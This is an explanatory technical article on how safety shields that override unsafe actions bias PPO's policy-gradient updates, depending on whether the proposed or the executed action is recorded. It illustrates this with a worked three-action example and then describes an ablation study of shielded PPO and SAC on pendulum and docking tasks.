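# What happens to PPO and other on-policy reinforcement learning when a shield replaces the agent's actions

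## What PPO assumes about actions and what a shield changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. On an industrial robot or a spacecraft, one bad action can wreck the hardware or hurt somebody. A common remedy is to place a component between the agent and its environment that checks each action before it takes effect, lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Engineers refer to such components as safety filters, safeguards or run time assurance; they are all called *shields* here.

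A shield protects the hardware, but it also changes the data the agent learns from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, makes an action more probable when things went better than expected after it and less probable when they went worse. With a shield, the *proposed action*, which the agent sampled, may differ from the *executed action*, which reached the environment. Whether an override spoils the learning calculation depends on which of the two actions is recorded and which policy is treated as having produced it, because parts of the calculation assume that the agent picked its own actions.

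### The policy gradient

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and samples an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a probability distribution over actions for each state. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase its expected value, $J(\theta)$.

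The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$.

To improve the policy by gradient ascent one needs the gradient of $J$. This looks hard, because a change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the second effect drops out:

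$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits $s$. This is the policy-gradient theorem. An agent cannot try every action in every state, so algorithms use the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the inner sum into an average over sampled actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

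The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the *score* of the action. It equals $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$. Sutton and colleagues explain that dividing by $\pi$ corrects for the policy sampling its preferred actions more often, so an action sampled six times as often as another gets a sixth of the weight each time. This correction is wrong if another mechanism helped choose the actions, because their actual frequencies then differ from their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$.

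The score also has mean zero when actions come from the policy itself, because $\sum_a \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. An algorithm can therefore subtract any function of the state, called a *baseline*, from the return without changing the expected gradient. The usual baseline is an estimate of $V^\pi(s)$, which turns $Q$ into the advantage and greatly reduces the noise. But if actions come from another distribution $\mu$ while the score still uses $\log \pi_\theta$, the sum $\sum_a \mu \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is generally nonzero, so subtracting a baseline can change the expected gradient.

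OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, notes that the environment does not depend on the policy parameters $\theta$, so its terms have zero gradient. A shield with fixed rules does not depend on $\theta$ either, which suggests that one way to handle it is to treat it as part of the environment.

### From the gradient to PPO

Algorithms that rely on this sampling argument are *on-policy*, meaning that their data must come from the policy under training or a very recent copy of it. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

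Nobody hands the algorithm the true advantage, so it has to estimate one from the rewards it saw and a learned value function $V$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the estimator that PPO implementations normally use:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

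Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than the value function predicted. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how many later steps count. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum is the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, which adds no bias however poor $V$ is but varies a lot from run to run. At $\lambda = 0$, only one step counts, so the estimate varies much less but is biased wherever $V$ is wrong. In their experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, $\lambda$ values between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best.

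Schulman and colleagues consider bias in a gradient estimate more serious than noise, because more data averages out noise, while bias can lead training to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however much data is used. The same reasoning applies to any bias a shield might add.

The formula for $\hat{A}_t$ contains rewards and states but no actions. In a shielded run, those rewards and states follow from the executed action, so the estimator still measures the actual outcome, whatever the agent proposed. The choice of which action to credit with that outcome comes afterwards.

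A plain policy-gradient method takes one step on a batch of data and then throws the batch away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several passes over the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that collected the data, so PPO weights each sample by an *importance ratio*, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

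$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The usual clip range is $\epsilon = 0.2$. If an action has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the sample contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability until the ratio reaches 0.8. The objective takes a minimum so that the clip applies only when the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favors. If an action with a negative advantage has become more probable, for example, its sample still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability.

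Clipping improved performance when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without any clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

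In each iteration on those tasks, PPO ran the current policy for 2,048 steps, computed the advantages, and made ten passes over the data in batches of 64 before collecting a fresh set. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the policy in the denominator of the ratio the behaviour policy, meaning the one that gathered the data. The design of ordinary PPO guarantees that the policy in the denominator did gather the data.

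PPO tolerates some bias. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat each iteration as one correct policy-gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. Under standard assumptions, including bounded rewards and a smooth policy, they prove that the bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the data was collected, so it is zero at first and stays small while the parameters remain close to where they started. But they assume that the old policy produced the data. If a shield produced part of the data and the algorithm treats all of it as coming from the unshielded policy, even the first step can be wrong, and keeping later steps short does not correct the error.

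### What PPO writes down

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) lists five values that PPO records at each step: the observation, the action, the reward, a value estimate and the log-probability of the action. PPO uses the reward and the value estimate to compute $\hat{A}_t$, and the stored log-probability to compute the denominator of the importance ratio. It recomputes the numerator on every pass by feeding the stored observation through the current network and reading off the probability of the stored action.

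Soft Actor-Critic, the off-policy algorithm in the same study, stores the observation, action, reward and next observation. It does not store the action's log-probability, because its updates do not depend on how likely the action was at the time.

### What a shield is and how to build one

The shield in the narrow sense comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves systems correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) require a shield to enforce a given safety specification at every step, both in training and in use. They also require it to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could endanger safety.

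Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's job is to save energy, which depends on the water level in a way that it has to discover. Construction of the shield happens before any learning:

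1. The designer writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that enters an error state as soon as the history breaks a rule.
2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment. It need not be exact, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do.
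3. The two are combined into a game. One player, the environment, picks the next observation; the other, the system, picks the action and loses if the play ever reaches an error state.
4. Solving the game yields the *winning region*, the states from which the system can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the play inside it.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It does this well before the tank is full because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and possibly nothing flows out. A simple alarm at the 100-litre mark would not look ahead in this way. The guarantee holds only if the coarse model covers the tank's real behaviour, so the proof would no longer apply if the real inflow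 could reach 4 litres a second.

Other shields don't use a game. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, use one that simulates the proposed action and switches to a backup controller if the backup could no longer recover afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reduces all such checks to a function that returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in a given state, and 0 otherwise. This function never accepts an unsafe action but may reject a safe one, so the agent's data may include unnecessary overrides.

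A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a *post-posed* shield checks the action after the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-posed shield also works with an agent that has already been trained, because the agent needs no information about the shield. They also suggest that the agent could rank actions and the shield would execute the highest-ranked safe one.

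Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by what happens to the action:

- *Action replacement* substitutes some safe action for an unsafe proposal, either a random one or the output of a failsafe controller.
- *Action projection* substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposal, by some measure of distance.
- *Action masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent samples.

Replacement and projection are post-posed, meaning they act after the agent proposes an action, so the executed action can differ from the proposed one. Masking is preemptive. It removes actions before the agent chooses, so there is only one action, but its probability depends on whether it is computed before or after the removal. Any of the three can be combined with an *intervention penalty*, a deduction from the reward whenever the shield intervenes.

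### Which action goes into the record

For post-posed shields, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent update on the executed action and its reward. The agent also assigns the unsafe action it proposed either a punishment or the same reward that the executed action earned. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because a punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and the shared reward gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues also allow several updates from a single step. This works for an algorithm that keeps a separate value estimate for each action, because the estimate does not depend on how often the action occurs. A policy gradient divides by $\pi$, so it does depend on that frequency.

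For PPO, Hamilton and colleagues define two kinds of update, which differ in what they record. A *proposed-action update* records the proposed action and its log-probability, as if there were no shield, with or without a penalty in the reward. An *executed-action update* records the executed action and the log-probability that the agent's unshielded policy gives it. The second seems more accurate at first, because it records the action that caused the outcome.

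Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that in some state the agent gives probability 0.60 to an unsafe action and 0.03 to the safe action that the shield substitutes for it. The substitute then reaches the environment with probability 0.63: 0.03 from the agent's own choice and 0.60 by way of the shield. The distribution that results from policy and shield together is the *executed policy*. In general, if the shield turns proposal $a$ in state $s$ into $f(s,a)$, the executed policy is

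$$\mu(b \mid s) = \sum_{a:\, f(s,a) = b} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

An executed-action update stores the logarithm of 0.03 for an action that occurs 63 percent of the time. The importance ratio does not reveal this mismatch, because its numerator and denominator both come from the unshielded policy and it starts at 1 as usual. A careless implementation can instead store the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one, so the ratio starts at 0.03/0.60, or 0.05, before any learning. If the advantage is positive, the sample then has a twentieth of its normal weight, and if it is negative, clipping removes its policy gradient entirely.

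The five entries that PPO stores are unambiguous while the agent acts alone. When a shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the implementer must choose whether to record the proposed or the executed action, and which policy to use to compute its log-probability.

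## A three-action example of the gradient bias

A problem with one state, one step and three actions is small enough to solve by hand and shows which ways of recording an override bias the gradient. The agent chooses among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. Action $c$ is unsafe, so whenever the agent proposes it, the shield executes $b$ instead.

| Proposed action | Probability | Executed action | Reward |
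|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | $a$ | 2 |
| $b$ | 0.3 | $b$ | 1 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | $b$ | 1 |

The agent's policy is a softmax: each action has one adjustable parameter, its *logit*, and an action's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all three exponentials. An episode lasts one step, so the return is simply the reward. With the shield on, its expected value is

$$J = 0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 1.5$$

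For a softmax, the derivative of $J$ with respect to the logit of action $i$ is $\pi_i (R_i - J)$, where $R_i$ is the reward that follows a proposal of $i$. In the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the true gradient is therefore

$$\nabla J = (0.25,\; -0.15,\; -0.10)$$

The agent should propose $a$ more often and the other two less often, because $b$ and $c$ both lead to a reward of 1, which is below the average of 1.5. An update rule is unbiased if its average over many samples equals this vector.

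### Recording the proposed action

The score of a softmax action is easy to write down. For the action's own logit it is 1 minus the action's probability, and for every other logit it is minus that other action's probability:

$$\text{score}(a) = (0.5, -0.3, -0.2), \quad \text{score}(b) = (-0.5, 0.7, -0.2), \quad \text{score}(c) = (-0.5, -0.3, 0.8)$$

A proposed-action update multiplies the score of the proposal by the reward minus a baseline $\beta$. In a fifth of the samples, that means multiplying the score of $c$ by the reward that $b$ earned. With $\beta = 0$ the average is

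$$0.5 \cdot 2 \cdot \text{score}(a) + 0.3 \cdot 1 \cdot \text{score}(b) + 0.2 \cdot 1 \cdot \text{score}(c) = (0.25,\; -0.15,\; -0.10)$$

This is the true gradient. Any other baseline gives the same gradient, because the three scores, weighted by their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to zero. The gradient is correct even though $c$ never reached the environment, because choosing $c$ still gives the agent a reward of 1.

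### Recording the executed action

An executed-action update uses the score of whatever reached the environment. The environment receives $a$ half the time and $b$ half the time, so the executed policy is $\mu = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. With $\beta = 0$ the average update is

$$0.5 \cdot 2 \cdot \text{score}(a) + 0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot \text{score}(b) = (0.25,\; 0.05,\; -0.30)$$

This raises the logit of $b$, although $b$ is worse than average. With the exact baseline, $\beta = 1.5$, the result is $(0.25, -0.25, 0)$, so the logit of $b$ falls too fast and the logit of $c$ does not change.

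The two answers differ because the scores no longer average to zero. Under the executed policy their mean is

$$0.5 \cdot \text{score}(a) + 0.5 \cdot \text{score}(b) = (0,\; 0.2,\; -0.2)$$

which is exactly $\mu - \pi$. Subtracting a baseline of $\beta$ therefore shifts the expected update by $\beta$ times this vector, so a device meant only to reduce noise now changes the direction of learning.

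One can also isolate the error. The proposed-action and executed-action updates agree on every step without an override, so the whole bias comes from the steps with one:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}_{\text{override}}\,(R - \beta)\,\big(\text{score}(\text{executed}) - \text{score}(\text{proposed})\big)\big]$$

In the example, the bias in the executed-action update equals $0.2\,(1 - \beta)\,(0, 1, -1)$. It shrinks as overrides become rarer, and it is zero if the substitute happens to earn exactly the baseline, which here means $\beta = 1$.

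With an exact baseline and a softmax that has a separate logit for each action, the executed-action update moves each safe logit by $\mu_i A_i$, where the true gradient has $\pi_i A_i$ and $A_i$ is the advantage. The signs agree, so a small step never lowers the return. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network, where actions and states share parameters, but it helps explain why a run that uses the executed-action update may still learn something.

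With a bad baseline, training can end at the worst policy. Suppose we subtract 3 from every reward, so that $a$ gives a reward of −1 and $b$ gives −2. This changes neither the task nor the true gradient. But the executed-action update with $\beta = 0$ becomes $(0.25, -0.55, 0.30)$, which raises $c$ faster than $a$. If training continues with this rule in small steps, the agent ends up proposing $c$ almost every time, the shield executes $b$ almost every time, and the return approaches −2.

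PPO's baseline is a learned value function, which is usually inaccurate early in training. Its errors add noise to a proposed-action update with full returns, but they bias an executed-action update wherever the shield intervenes.

### What the importance ratio does with each record

In an executed-action update, the ratio starts each batch at 1, which hides the mismatch. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped objective agrees to first order with the unclipped one near the old parameters, so the first step is exactly the biased update above. Clipping has no effect yet, and a log of how many samples were clipped would look normal.

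*The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO* (Liu, 2026) derives the policy that results when a mismatched update is optimized fully. It studies a general objective that rewards a higher ratio for better actions and penalizes ratios far from 1, with one policy in the denominator and another supplying the data. If the advantages average to zero under the denominator policy, the solution with the common KL penalty is biased toward actions that are more frequent in the data. The −0.25 above, where the over-represented action $b$ fell too quickly, differs because a single gradient step keeps the data frequency as a multiplier. In Liu's full solution, the frequency multiplies both the gain and the penalty, so it cancels except in the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The formula also divides by each action's data probability, so it is undefined for $c$, which the data never contains.

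If an implementation mixes the records, pairing $b$ with the stored log-probability of $c$, the ratio starts at 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, already above the usual upper limit of 1.2. What happens next depends on the sign of the advantage:

- If the advantage is positive, the objective takes the smaller of $1.5A$ and $1.2A$. That is $1.2A$, a constant, so the sample contributes no gradient.
- If the advantage is negative, $1.5A$ is the smaller value. The sample keeps its gradient and pushes $b$ down with one and a half times the normal weight.

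So the update does not reinforce a good substitute, and it discourages a bad one too strongly. In the example, the advantage of $b$ is −0.5 and the average first step is $(0.275, -0.285, 0.01)$, which slightly raises the logit of the unsafe action. If the unsafe proposal was more likely than the substitute, the ratio starts below 1 and the pattern reverses.

A milder form of this problem occurs when PPO trains on old data. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "utilization collapse", in which many stale samples contribute no gradient because their ratios have drifted outside the clip range, so the computation spent on them is wasted. In a mixed record, the ratio is out of range before any learning has happened.

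With continuous actions the numbers get absurd. Take a Gaussian policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, a proposal of 1.0 and an executed action of 0.5. The executed action lies five standard deviations from the mean, so the mixed ratio is

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5^2\big) = \exp(-12.5) \approx 0.0000037$$

The sample gets practically no weight when the advantage is positive and none when it is negative, because it is then clipped. Softer clipping would not help. Lu and colleagues replace the hard limits with a smooth weight, $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho/\sigma)^2)$, which multiplies this sample by about $10^{-34}$ when $\sigma = 1$. The ratio compares the probabilities of two different actions, so no rule for limiting large or small ratios can make it meaningful.

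If both log-probabilities are computed for the action 0.5, the ratio starts at 1, but the score with respect to the mean is −50, five times as large in magnitude as for an action one standard deviation away. A negative advantage then pushes the mean upward, away from 0.5 and further into the region where the shield intervenes. Clipping limits the harm because the ratio leaves the clipping range once the mean has moved by about 0.004.

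### Weighting the samples

There are two natural ways to repair an executed-action update. One keeps the log-probability of the agent's policy $\pi$ and weights each sample to make up for the shield's part in choosing it. The other uses the log-probability of the executed policy $\mu$. Their average updates are in the last two rows:

| Update | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, $\log \pi$ | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |
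| Executed action, $\log \pi$ | (0.25, 0.05, −0.30) | (0.25, −0.25, 0) |
| Executed action, $\log \pi$, weighted by $\pi/\mu$ | (0.35, −0.09, −0.26) | (0.20, −0.18, −0.02) |
| Executed action, $\log \mu$ | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |

Weighting by $\pi/\mu$ is the standard method for data from another policy. Here $a$ gets a weight of 0.5/0.5, or 1, and $b$ gets 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The weights correct for the extra appearances of $b$, but they cannot supply samples of $c$, because the shield never executes it. The result is the gradient of a problem in which the reward for $c$ equals the baseline, so a baseline of 0 gives $c$ a reward of 0 and a baseline of 1.5 gives it 1.5. With positive rewards for the other actions, a baseline of 0 acts as a built-in penalty on unsafe proposals, but if those rewards were negative, it would make $c$ the most attractive action.

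The method requires the data to include every action that the agent's policy might choose, but $c$ is outside the *support* of $\mu$, the set of actions that $\mu$ chooses with positive probability. As a result, the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1. The missing 0.2 is the probability of an override.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use the support condition to explain why shielded policy gradients can converge to poor policies. They consider shields that reject proposed actions until one is safe, combined with updates that use the log-probability of the unshielded policy. Such a shield does break the condition, but missing support is only part of the problem. If a shield let $c$ through half the time, the executed policy would be $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. Every action would then have nonzero probability, but the scores of $\pi$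 would still average $(0, 0.1, -0.1)$. Full support makes it possible to weight the update correctly, but without that weighting the update is still biased.

PPO has a version with this kind of weighting built in. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, observe that the old policy in PPO serves two separate purposes. As the denominator of an importance weight, it has to be the policy that collected the data. As the reference point for clipping, any recent policy will do. Their *decoupled* objective uses a different policy for each:

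$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

To test it, they delayed training on fresh data by a fixed number of iterations in 16 video games with randomly generated levels. When the denominator used a recent policy that had not collected the data, training became highly unstable even with short delays. With the decoupled objective, performance barely suffered until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. Using the policy that collected the data for both purposes gave correct weights but slowed learning when delays were short.

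The experiment is good evidence that a wrong denominator matters in practice. It is weaker evidence that decoupling would fix a shield, because an outdated neural network still gives every action some probability, while a shield never executes the actions it blocks. Setting $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ to the executed policy and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ to the agent's old policy again gives weights of 1 and 0.6, so the first step is the weighted update in the table. That update treats $c$ as an action whose reward equals the baseline.

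Decoupled PPO is used in training language models, where the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes how verl, a software library for such training, handles this difference by tracking three policies: the one that generated the data, the reference for clipping, and the one being updated. The same method also handles data from outdated workers and stored data. verl caps the weight for each token, typically at a value between 1.5 and 5, to keep rare large weights from dominating.

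A cap of that kind would have no effect on the shield's data, because a shield that passes safe actions unchanged can only increase their probability, so $\pi/\mu$ never exceeds 1.

Li also describes a faster mode that uses the data-collecting policy directly in PPO's clipped ratio. With the shield, the ratio for $b$ would start at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, below the lower limit of 0.8. Because $b$ has a negative advantage, clipping would remove the gradient of every sample of $b$, including those where the agent proposed $b$.

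### Using the executed policy's own log-probability

Nothing is missing if the update concerns the distribution that actually produced the actions. The environment receives $b$ whenever the agent proposes $b$ or $c$, so the right log-probability for it is $\log(0.3 + 0.2)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log(\pi_b + \pi_c) = 0.6 \cdot \text{score}(b) + 0.4 \cdot \text{score}(c) = (-0.5,\; 0.3,\; 0.2)$$

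The factors 0.6 and 0.4 are the probabilities that the agent proposed $b$ or $c$, respectively, given that $b$ was executed. This vector and the unchanged score of $a$ average to zero under $\mu$, so the baseline again adds no bias, and the expected update is the true gradient.

This is also less noisy than recording the proposal, because it replaces the proposal's score with the average over all proposals that would have had the same effect. In the example, with a baseline of 1.5, every sample gives $(0.25, -0.15, -0.10)$. Averaging never adds noise, but it removes all of it here only because $a$ and $b$ happen to be equally likely to reach the environment.

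PPO's clipping also depends on whether the ratio is computed for proposed or executed actions. Suppose an update shifts 0.05 of probability from $b$ to $c$. The executed policy doesn't change, so its ratio for $b$ stays at 1. But the proposed-action ratios become 0.83 for $b$ and 1.25 for $c$, so PPO may clip a change that has no effect on the environment.

To compute the probability of an executed action, the algorithm has to know every proposal that leads to it. With three actions, this takes three calls to the shield. For a continuous action clipped to a bound, the sum over proposals becomes an integral. Both log-probabilities in PPO's ratio must also come from the executed policy, and the numerator must be recomputed from $\pi_\theta(b) + \pi_\theta(c)$ as the parameters change. Yang and colleagues build their method on the same principle, with a shield that reduces the probability of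 each action according to its risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that the resulting distribution can go directly into PPO because the shield's calculations are differentiable. But a designer who only wants an unbiased gradient with a fixed shield can record the proposed action, whose log-probability PPO has already computed.

### When the shield may count as part of the environment

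The proposed-action update was correct in the example because the rule "replace $c$ with $b$" did not depend on the logits. The argument carries over to longer episodes. If the shield turns proposal $a_t$ into $f(s_t, a_t)$, the probability of an episode is

$$p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; P\big(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, f(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

After taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $\theta$, only the scores of the proposed actions remain, because the shield is part of the transition probability $P$, which does not depend on $\theta$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines the shielded environment this way for shields that substitute the nearest safe action. It assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, so that there is always exactly one nearest action and $f$ is well defined. The paper analyzes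 only algorithms that follow directly from the policy-gradient theorem and leaves out PPO. For PPO, the argument covers the first step on each batch, and later steps have the same drift as they would without a shield.

The shield may also choose at random, as long as its probabilities are fixed for each state and proposal. If it tossed a coin between $a$ and $b$ whenever the agent proposed $c$, then $c$ would be worth 1.5 on average, and the proposed-action update would learn that value correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues also require the probabilities to stay constant over time, so that the shield and the environment can be treated as one Markov decision process, to which the usual convergence proofs apply. Their own construction meets this requirement because it picks an arbitrary but fixed safe substitute. Retuning the shield between batches violates the requirement, although each batch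 still yields a valid gradient for the shield that was active at the time. If the override depends on the agent's whole policy, the shield's rule depends on $\theta$ and the argument fails.

A shield built from temporal logic is an automaton whose decisions can depend on what happened earlier. In the water-tank example, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. If the agent observes only that the water level is 50 litres and proposes to close the valve, the shield keeps the valve open if it opened one second ago but lets it close if it opened four seconds ago. The same observation and proposal can therefore lead to different results.

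The convergence argument therefore assumes that the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's during training. Alshiekh and colleagues allow an exception for rules about the current moment only, such as keeping the level within limits, provided that the current observation also determines the state of the coarse model. Once training has finished, the agent needs no information about its shield.

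Hidden memory only partly breaks PPO. The episode formula still holds if the policy conditions on the water level alone, so an update based on full returns remains unbiased. But the value function must average over valve timings it cannot observe, which adds bias whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The best policy based on the level alone may also be worse than one that uses the timing as well. Adding the seconds since the last switch to the observation is a simple fix.

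### Update rules designed for other learners

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record in the literature on provably safe reinforcement learning. A "naive" record contains the proposed action, an "adaption penalty" record adds a penalty when the shield intervenes, and a "safe action" record contains the executed action. With "both", the agent learns from the penalized proposal and the executed action. They expect the naive record to suit on-policy learning and the safe-action record to suit off-policy learning, because the executed action did not come from the current policy. The three-action problem supports this expectation, since the naive record gives PPO the right gradient.

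The method of Alshiekh and colleagues is classified as "safe action", but when its shield corrects an action, the agent also makes a second update on the unsafe action it proposed, using either a punishment or the same reward as the safe action.

Those rules suit learners that keep a separate value estimate for each action, and Alshiekh and colleagues tested only learners of this kind, namely Q-learning, deep Q-learning and SARSA. SARSA is on-policy, and it learned the best policy for the water tank considerably faster with a shield than without one. So an on-policy method can learn from the executed action, and the difficulty is specific to methods that use the score.

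A policy gradient computed with these rules would count every override twice. In the three-action problem, the shared-reward rule adds an extra term, $0.2\,(1 - \beta)\,\text{score}(b)$, to the correct gradient. With the exact baseline, the total is $(0.30, -0.22, -0.08)$, which still points in a reasonable direction. But if we add 2 to every reward, so that the reward is 4 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, and use a baseline of 0, the average update becomes $(-0.05, 0.27, -0.22)$. This update lowers the logit of the best action, and a small step along it reduces the expected return.

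Penalizing the proposed action does not itself bias the gradient. If $c$ receives a reward of −1 and the agent updates only on the proposed action, the gradient is $(0.45, -0.03, -0.42)$, which is unbiased for the task with that penalty. The bias comes from also updating on $b$, which adds the same extra term under either rule.

Under the rules of Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent that ranks its actions can update on all of them, so ranking three actions can lead to four updates in a single step. In one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the agent with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received punishments learned a worse path.

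A policy-gradient agent can use rankings too, if it treats the whole ranking as one action. Suppose it draws actions without replacement until it reaches a safe one. The ranking "$c$, then $a$" has probability $0.2 \times 0.5/0.8 = 0.125$, and the agent should make one update with the logarithm of that probability. The expected return is 1.625, because an unsafe proposal now often leads to $a$. The average update is $(0.234, -0.234, 0)$ for any baseline, the true gradient of that return.

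## PPO and SAC trained under run time assurance

The three-action example shows that an executed-action update is biased, but not how much the bias matters when a neural network learns a control task. The largest direct test is an ablation study, which changes one part of a system at a time to isolate its effect. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with PPO or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and varied the shield, the recorded action and the penalty for unsafe behavior. When PPO recorded the executed action, it balanced a pendulum noticeably worse and almost never learned to dock a spacecraft. SAC balanced the pendulum equally well whichever action it recorded.

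Distrust of earlier comparisons prompted this ablation study. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022) describes pendulum experiments in which the safe learner's trials started closer to upright than the ordinary learner's. When Hamilton gave both learners the same starts, the safe one often learned more slowly. The ablation study therefore keeps the starting conditions and hyperparameters fixed within each task and algorithm. It trains ten agents with different random seeds in every setting and tests each final policy 100 times, both with the shield on and with it off.

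### Four shields and five training settings

A *simplex* shield is a form of action replacement in which a backup controller takes over if the agent's proposed action would take the system out of a safe set of states. An *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) is a form of action projection that solves a small optimization problem at every step.

Each type has an explicit and an implicit version. In the explicit version, the designer defines the safe set in advance. The implicit version simulates the backup controller to check whether it could keep the system safe after the proposed action.

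Hamilton and colleagues combined the shields with five training settings:

| Setting | Shield during training | Action and log-probability PPO stores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Proposed | None |
| Penalized baseline | No | Proposed | For breaking a safety constraint |
| Shield only | Yes | Proposed | None |
| Shield with penalty | Yes | Proposed | When the shield intervenes |
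| Corrected action | Yes | Executed | None |

SAC stores the same actions and rewards. The pendulum experiments use the implicit simplex shield with every setting except the penalized baseline, which gives eight combinations across the two algorithms. The docking experiments use all five settings with all four shields in both two and three dimensions, which gives another 80 across the two algorithms. Each of the 88 combinations is trained with ten seeds, for a total of 880 agents.

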